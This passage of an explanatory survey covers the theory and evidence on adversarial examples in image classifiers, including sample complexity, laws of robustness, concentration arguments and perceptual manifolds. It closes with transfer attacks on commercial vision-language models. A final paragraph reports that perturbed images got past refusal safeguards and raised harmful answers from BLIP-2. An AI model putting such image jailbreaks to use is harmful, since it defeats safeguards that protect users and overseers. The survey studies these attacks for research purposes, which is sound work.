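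The noise does not cancel under attack. With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5, the attack lowers the score by 0.5 × 4.1 × 10,000, or about 20,000. The average score is only 10,000, so accuracy falls to almost zero. Averaging three examples gives 8% accuracy under attack. Averaging ten reduces the average weight to 1.5, which raises accuracy under attack to 99.5%. A robust classifier therefore exists for this problem, but one example is not enough to find it.

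Schmidt and colleagues proved that no learner can avoid this gap. They chose the noise level so that one example is enough for 99% clean accuracy. If the number of examples is below a constant times

ε²√d / log d,

then every learning algorithm does hardly better under attack than a coin toss, on average over random choices of θ. Averaging about ε²√d examples is enough to succeed. For a fixed ε, robust learning therefore takes roughly √d times as many examples as ordinary learning. Leaving out constants and the logarithm, that is a factor of 55 for inputs the size of a CIFAR-10 image.

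The theorem depends on how the data are distributed. In a second model, every coordinate is +1 or −1 and agrees with the class's pattern slightly more than half the time. Linear classifiers again need many more examples to become robust. But a classifier that first rounds each coordinate to +1 or −1 erases any perturbation smaller than 1, so it needs no more examples to become robust than to classify unperturbed data. Schmidt and colleagues think this explains why MNIST, whose pixels are nearly all black or white, is much easier to defend than CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10, their adversarially trained network fitted the attacked training images completely but labelled only 47% of attacked test images correctly, as one would expect if it had too little training data.

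### Unlabelled images are enough

Robust learning may not need many more labels, the expensive part of a dataset, than ordinary learning does. Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, used the same Gaussian model to study self-training, in which a classifier trained on a few labelled examples labels the rest. In the example above, the one-example classifier is right 99.99% of the time on unmodified inputs, so ten unlabelled inputs are nearly as useful as ten labelled ones. They proved more generally that self-training can produce a robust classifier with only as many labels as ordinary accuracy requires, though it needs a constant factor more inputs than training on fully labelled data. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) reports a similar theorem.

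Irrelevant inputs weaken self-training. If only a tenth of the unlabelled inputs belong to either class, it needs ten times as many relevant ones to reach the same robustness.

Carmon and colleagues then added 500,000 unlabelled photographs to the CIFAR-10 training set. With the TRADES objective, accuracy under their strongest attack was 62.5%, compared with 55.4% for TRADES without the extra photographs. Ordinary self-training on the same photographs gave 96.4% clean accuracy but 0% robust accuracy. These results separate the effect of data from that of the objective more cleanly than the leaderboard does. The extra photographs improved robustness only when combined with a robust objective.

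On SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, adding 531,000 training images with their labels removed raised robust accuracy by 4 to 10 points. Restoring the true labels added at most one more point. The shortage is therefore mainly of images, not labels, and image generators can now partly fill it.

### How large a smooth network must be

A network that fits its training data may have to be very large to do so smoothly. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, measure smoothness by the Lipschitz constant L, the fastest rate at which the network's output can change. Suppose n training inputs have d dimensions, the labels contain some random noise, and a network with p weights fits the labels more closely than the noise should allow. Then, up to constants and logarithms,

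L ≥ √(nd/p).

If a network has as many weights as there are training images, L is at least √d, or 55 for CIFAR-10. Lowering L to about 1 requires nd weights, which is d times as many.

The proof starts with a single smooth function, chosen before anyone sees the data. In high dimensions, its outputs cluster tightly around their average, so it is very unlikely to match random labels of +1 and −1. The chance that it fits all n labels is at most about exp(−nd/L²). A network with p weights can represent roughly eᵖ noticeably different functions. For one of them to have a fair chance of fitting, p must be at least about nd/L², which rearranges to the bound above.

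Bubeck and Sellke also give an estimate for real images, which they call highly speculative. ImageNet has 14 million images in their count, with about 200,000 colour values each. If the images vary in only a few thousand dimensions or fewer, a robust network would need 10 to 100 billion weights. LipNeXt has two billion, 5 to 50 times fewer. For MNIST, the same reasoning gives 1 to 10 million weights. In the experiments of Mądry and colleagues, robust accuracy on MNIST jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 weights and reached 95% at about 3 million. The estimate was therefore at least closer than the usual rule of one weight per example, which gives 60,000.

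A network can avoid the bound by not fitting the noise. Bubeck and Sellke point out that early stopping does this, which may partly explain why it helps adversarial training. Copying a large smooth network into a small one does not avoid the bound, because it applies to the small network too.

The bound also depends on the clustering property, isoperimetry, which holds for normal distributions and some curved surfaces but may not hold for photographs. In *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, Wu, Huang and Zhang (2022) dropped this assumption and proved a weaker bound for neural networks, √(n/p), that does not grow with the dimension. According to *Does Order Matter* (2026), later work extended such laws from squared error to the losses common in classification.

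Under these assumptions, a large network is necessary but not sufficient for a smooth fit. The network can represent one, but the theorem gives no reason to expect training to find it, and the optimiser's implicit bias can favour a less smooth fit.

### Robust classifiers that are hard to learn

Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn doubt that a lack of data is the main obstacle. They proved that for many kinds of data, including data from a smooth generative model, a modest number of examples is enough to find a robust classifier if one exists. But their method may have to compare exponentially many candidate classifiers.

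They then constructed a task that no efficient algorithm in a broad class can learn robustly. The inputs look like normally distributed noise in nearly every direction. In a few hidden directions, the two classes are far apart, but their averages, variances and many higher statistics match those of the noise. One further coordinate reveals the label, but a tiny perturbation can reverse the label it indicates. An ordinary learner quickly finds this coordinate and classifies clean inputs almost perfectly, while a robust learner has to find the hidden directions.

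The proof covers statistical query algorithms, which learn only from approximate averages over the data. Gradient descent is one of these, because a gradient is an average over examples. Any such algorithm needs a number of queries that grows exponentially with the dimension, even though a robust classifier exists and relatively few examples are enough to determine it. Changing the loss function would not help a learner that relies on such averages.

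*Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* (Bubeck, Lee and colleagues, 2018) extended the result to every polynomial-time algorithm. In its task, one class is truly random bits and the other is the output of a generator built from the product of two secret primes. Someone who knows the primes can easily tell the classes apart, even after changes comparable in size to the inputs. Without the primes, a polynomial-time learner can do no better than guess, unless a standard cryptographic assumption is false. As before, adding a coordinate that reveals the label makes ordinary learning easy.

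Neither construction resembles photographs, and Bubeck and colleagues do not claim that image classification is hard for this reason. But given their results, we cannot assume that an efficient learner can find a robust classifier whenever one exists.

Computational hardness can also hinder the attacker. *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (2019) describes a classifier that has adversarial examples, but an attacker with limited computation cannot feasibly find them. Unlike gradient masking, which a better attack can defeat, this protection relies on a problem in cryptography or complexity theory that researchers believe to be hard.

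### When nearly every input is close to a boundary

In high dimensions, a surface that divides a space in half passes close to nearly every point. On a sphere of radius 1 in 3,072 dimensions, a point's typical distance from the equator is about 1/√3,072, or 0.018. No other boundary that splits the sphere in half has fewer points near it than the equator does.

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, turned this into a theorem about classifiers. If a class has points spread evenly over the sphere and the classifier gives its label to at most half the sphere, the share of these points that are mislabelled or within ε of a wrong label is at least

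1 − 0.63 · exp(−(d − 1)ε²/2).

For d = 3,072 and ε = 0.05, this is 98.7%, whatever the classifier.

Photographs do not lie on a sphere, so Shafahi and colleagues also proved a version for images with colour values between 0 and 1. For ℓ2 perturbations, the share is at least

1 − U · exp(−2πε²) / (2πε),

where U is the highest density that the class reaches anywhere, compared with a density of 1 for images of uniform random noise. For noise images and ε = 1, the share is 99.97%. But suppose that each colour value in a class varied independently over only half its range. U would then be 2 to the power of 3,072, and the formula would guarantee nothing until ε reached about 18.4, compared with the usual budget of 0.5. Real classes are probably even more concentrated. Under the ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, this formula guarantees nothing even for noise images.

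Shafahi and colleagues also showed that high dimension alone does not make classifiers vulnerable. They enlarged MNIST digits by replacing each pixel with a square of identical pixels. Doubling the width quadruples the number of dimensions, but the best possible classifier then withstands ℓ2 perturbations exactly twice as large, and the ℓ2 norm of the image also doubles. Adversarially trained networks followed this prediction. Ordinarily trained networks became much more fragile on the enlarged digits, which must be due to poor training rather than geometry. CIFAR-10 images have about as many dimensions as digits enlarged to 56 by 56 pixels, yet CIFAR-10 classifiers were far more vulnerable. Shafahi and colleagues suggest that this is because CIFAR-10's classes are more varied.

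An experiment by Gilmer and colleagues, which Bubeck and colleagues discuss, also gives reason not to blame geometry too quickly. Neural networks learned to distinguish points on two high-dimensional spheres with the same centre but different radii, yet most points had adversarial examples nearby. A classifier that measures distance from the centre is robust on the same task.

### What a smooth image generator would imply

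Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, replaced the assumption about density with one about how images are generated. They supposed that a generator turns a list of normally distributed numbers into an image, and that changing the list by a distance r changes the image by at most L·r. If no class makes up more than half the images, then for any classifier a perturbation of length 2L can change the label of at least 83% of images. With 100 numbers in the list and L scaled to 1, a typical image has a length of about 10, so the perturbation is 20% of that length, and with 10,000 numbers it is 2%.

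They estimated L for CIFAR-10 from a generator with 100 input numbers. The bound implies that a quarter of images have an adversarial perturbation with an ℓ2 length at most 10% of the image's own. For an image with colour values near 0.5, that is about 2.8, more than five times the usual budget of 0.5. Perturbations of 0.2% of the image's length were enough to fool an adversarially trained network on a quarter of images, and 0.02% was enough for an ordinary network. The bound is therefore 50 times the length that fooled the adversarially trained network, and it does not rule out a perfect score at the usual budget. A generator that imitates photographs better could give a different bound.

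Human vision is another reason to think that robust classification may be possible. People recognise objects in pictures that fool networks, which Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn count as evidence that a robust classifier exists. Fawzi and colleagues conclude that if human vision withstands all small perturbations, a smooth generator with a very large number of inputs cannot describe natural images.

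The objection is strong at commonly used budgets but weaker as a general claim. Nobody can compute gradients through a person's visual system, so people have never faced a white-box attack. The human study on CIFAR-10 also found that people misclassify some images produced by attacks on robust networks. Human performance shows that much more robustness is possible than networks now have, but it doesn't show that perfect robustness is possible.

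### The images that a network accepts as a cat

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, propose that the relevant dimension is a property of the network rather than of the data. They define a network's perceptual manifold for a class as the set of all images that the network assigns to that class with a probability above 0.9. For the class "cat", the set includes cat photographs and any other image that the network confidently labels as a cat.

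To sample from this set, they started with an image of random noise and used gradient ascent to raise the probability of the chosen class, stopping once it passed 0.9. They repeated this up to a million times per class. Then they measured how many directions the resulting images spread over, using the participation ratio:

(λ₁ + … + λ_D)² / (λ₁² + … + λ_D²).

Each λ is the variance of the images along one of the D main directions in which they vary. The ratio is 3,072 if the variance is the same in all 3,072 directions, and 1 if it is all in one direction. A second estimate, based on the distances from each image to its two nearest neighbours, gives only a lower bound for sets of high dimension.

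| Network | Dimensions of the image | Participation ratio, network's set | Participation ratio, photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | about 3,060 | about 10 |
| Most robust networks, CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | about 250 | about 10 |
| Ordinary ResNet-50, ImageNet | 150,528 | over 130,000 | about 20 |
| CLIP, small images of cats | 3,072 | 2,650 | 10 |
| CLIP, full-size images | 150,528 | over 135,000 | about 20 |

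The nearest-neighbour method gave at least 500 dimensions for the ordinary CIFAR-10 network, about 150 for the most robust ones and about 20 for photographs. Volume usually grows exponentially with dimension, so Salvatore and colleagues conclude that networks confidently accept exponentially many images that people would reject. They call this exponential misalignment. They argue that if the "cat" set extends in nearly every direction, every photograph of a dog lies close to it.

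CLIP is a test of whether a different objective and much more data remove the problem. It learned to match pictures with captions from a massive collection, without a fixed list of classes. Photographs usually have a similarity of about 0.3 to a vague caption such as "an image of a cat", and white noise scores about 0.25. Salvatore and colleagues searched for images with a similarity of at least 0.6. The images they found looked like noise and spread over nearly all the dimensions. A caption of meaningless letters gave almost the same result as "a photo of a bedroom".

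They next compared 18 CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench. The more robust a network was, the fewer dimensions its sets had, and the further gradient ascent had to move an image of random noise to reach them. The pattern also held on ImageNet. In one CIFAR-10 network with 71% robust accuracy, the sets for deer, dogs and horses had participation ratios of 80 to 140, and some samples looked like those animals. In another with 43% robust accuracy, the ratios were about 1,400 to 3,000 and every sample looked like noise. Even in the most robust networks, the sets' main directions of variation were hardly closer to those of photographs than random directions were.

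### Why the correlation does not establish a cause

Salvatore and colleagues believe that high dimension causes fragility, and that no network can become robust without reducing the dimension. Their comparison doesn't establish this, because the robust networks were adversarially trained. That training might have reduced the dimension by making the networks robust, or changed both properties independently. None of the 18 networks was trained to reduce the dimension directly. Training a network to do this, and then measuring its robust accuracy with adaptive attacks, would be a much better test.

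The sampling method may also create some of the correlation. For a fragile network, gradient ascent passes the 0.9 threshold almost at once, so the final image is nearly the same as the random noise it started from. A million images of pure noise have a participation ratio of about 3,063, and the ordinary network's figure was about 3,060. For a million noise images of ImageNet size, the ratio is about 131,000, which is also close to the reported figure. The measured dimension may therefore mostly reflect how far the search had to move the image, which is itself a kind of robustness.

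Robust networks usually give their correct answers on CIFAR-10 a probability of only 60% to 70%, while ordinary networks often exceed 95%. A fixed threshold of 0.9 therefore also selects images that a robust network classifies with unusually high confidence, but typical images for an ordinary network.

A simplified model by Salvatore and colleagues provides some theoretical support. It treats the set as a randomly placed ellipsoid in 3,072 dimensions. The average squared distance from a random point to the ellipsoid was about 500 when the ellipsoid had few dimensions and about 50 when it filled all of them. But a squared distance of 50 is an ℓ2 length of about 7, still 14 times the usual budget of 0.5, so the model doesn't explain why perturbations within that budget succeed.

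They checked one weakness in their method by starting from photographs of other classes instead of noise. The distances were slightly shorter and correlated closely with those measured from noise. The study is convincing evidence that networks, including the most robust ones, give confident labels to images that mean nothing to people, but its explanation of why small perturbations work remains a hypothesis.

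### When the right answer changes and the model's does not

For all the robust accuracies above, an attack succeeds if the classifier's answer differs from the original label. An attacker can also change what the picture shows without changing the classifier's answer. If someone turns a 7 into a 1 and the classifier still answers "7", it is wrong, but it counts as robust under the usual test.

Two changes to an MNIST digit can have nearly the same ℓ2 length but different effects on how people read it. Switching 25 pixels between black and white gives a length of 5 and can make people read a different digit. Changing all 784 pixels by 0.18 in random directions gives about the same length but leaves the digit readable. A classifier that ignores every change of length 5 will misread the digit when the 25 switched pixels have turned it into another one. A classifier that reacts to changes of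 this length may misread the digit with random noise. No single budget treats both correctly, because the norm measures how much the pixels change, regardless of whether people still read the same digit.

Adversarial training and certified training both reward a classifier for keeping the same answer under every perturbation within the budget, even when a perturbation changes the true label. A certificate does not rule out this error, since it proves only that the answer stays constant.

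Researchers can define the error differently. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples* (2026) separates definitions that look for a change in the prediction from those that compare the prediction with the true label of the altered image. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn use the latter in their introduction, so that f being the true labelling and h the classifier, an attack succeeds when

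h(x + δ) ≠ f(x + δ).

This counts both kinds of mistake, but it is hard to apply in practice because someone has to establish the true label of every altered picture, and an attack may generate thousands of candidates for each image. Even the human study on CIFAR-10 covered only the attacked images that the network mislabelled.

### Changes outside the budget

Many changes that leave a picture's meaning intact are too large for any of the usual budgets. If a picture consists of black and white vertical stripes one pixel wide, moving it sideways by one pixel turns every black pixel white and every white pixel black. The ℓ∞ norm of the change is 1, the largest possible, though a person sees the same stripes. A budget large enough to allow this shift would also allow any picture to be changed into any other.

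Training within a norm budget therefore gives little assurance about these changes. For example, the two adversarially trained networks in the comparison with the Robust Diffusion Classifier failed on nearly every image when an attack moved pixels slightly. Developers can add shifts, rotations or fog to the training attack, but they have to think of each kind of change in advance, and a real attacker can choose another. The theoretical limits have the same gap, because Fawzi and colleagues bound the length of a perturbation but not how visible it would be to a person.

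### Attacks on commercial vision-language models

Researchers can test whether scale and data have solved the problem by attacking vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures in words. These models are much larger than the classifiers on RobustBench and were trained on far more images. Companies keep the weights of the leading models secret, so researchers mostly use transfer attacks, which they compute on public models such as CLIP and then apply to the leading models.

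*ADVEDM* (2025) altered 100 photographs to change which objects appear in a model's output. It changed each pixel value by at most 16/255 (an ℓ∞ limit), four times the usual limit for ImageNet. The attacks ran for 30 steps against four public image encoders at once. Its two methods still often worked on GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.5, but their success rates were about 20% and 30% lower than when the attacker had partial knowledge of the target. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) also finds that plain transfer attacks do less well on commercial models. To make up for this, its attack on GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-5.4 uses several public models and random variations of the image.

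*On Success and Simplicity* (2026) tests smaller commercial models by altering pictures and their captions together, then asking each model whether the two match. The table shows the success rates of one established attack, SGA.

| Model | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 69.0% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 68.6% |
| GPT-5 nano | 32.9% |
| GPT-5 mini | 47.4% |

The attack succeeded less often on the newer generation, but within that generation it succeeded more often on mini than on nano. Because the captions changed too, these rates do not measure the effect of the pictures alone.

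Examples from October 2026 show that newer systems can still make gross errors. In *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026), a GPT-5 model, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 received altered pictures through their ordinary web pages. All three described a panda as a dog, and a pizza as elephants in their natural surroundings. These are selected successes, so they prove that such perturbations exist but don't show how common they are.

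Attack success varies widely between open models. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) tested an attack meant to make small models describe one picture as another chosen at random. At the larger budgets, the attack succeeded over 45% of the time on Granite-Vision-3.2-2B but only about 2% of the time on Phi-3.5-Vision. Phi-3.5-Vision may be more robust, or the attack may suit it badly. Finding out which would require testing an attack adapted to that model.

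Perturbations can also make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests. *FIU researchers reveal how altered images can bypass AI safeguards* (Zimmerman, 2026) reports that altered images nearly doubled the number of harmful answers in tests with BLIP-2, a research model.

The commercial results show that scale and data alone have not solved the problem, even though the attackers could not see the weights. They are weaker evidence of how robust these models are, because a transfer attack can miss perturbations that a white-box attack would find. If transfer attacks succeed less often on a new model, it may be more robust, or it may only resemble the public models less.
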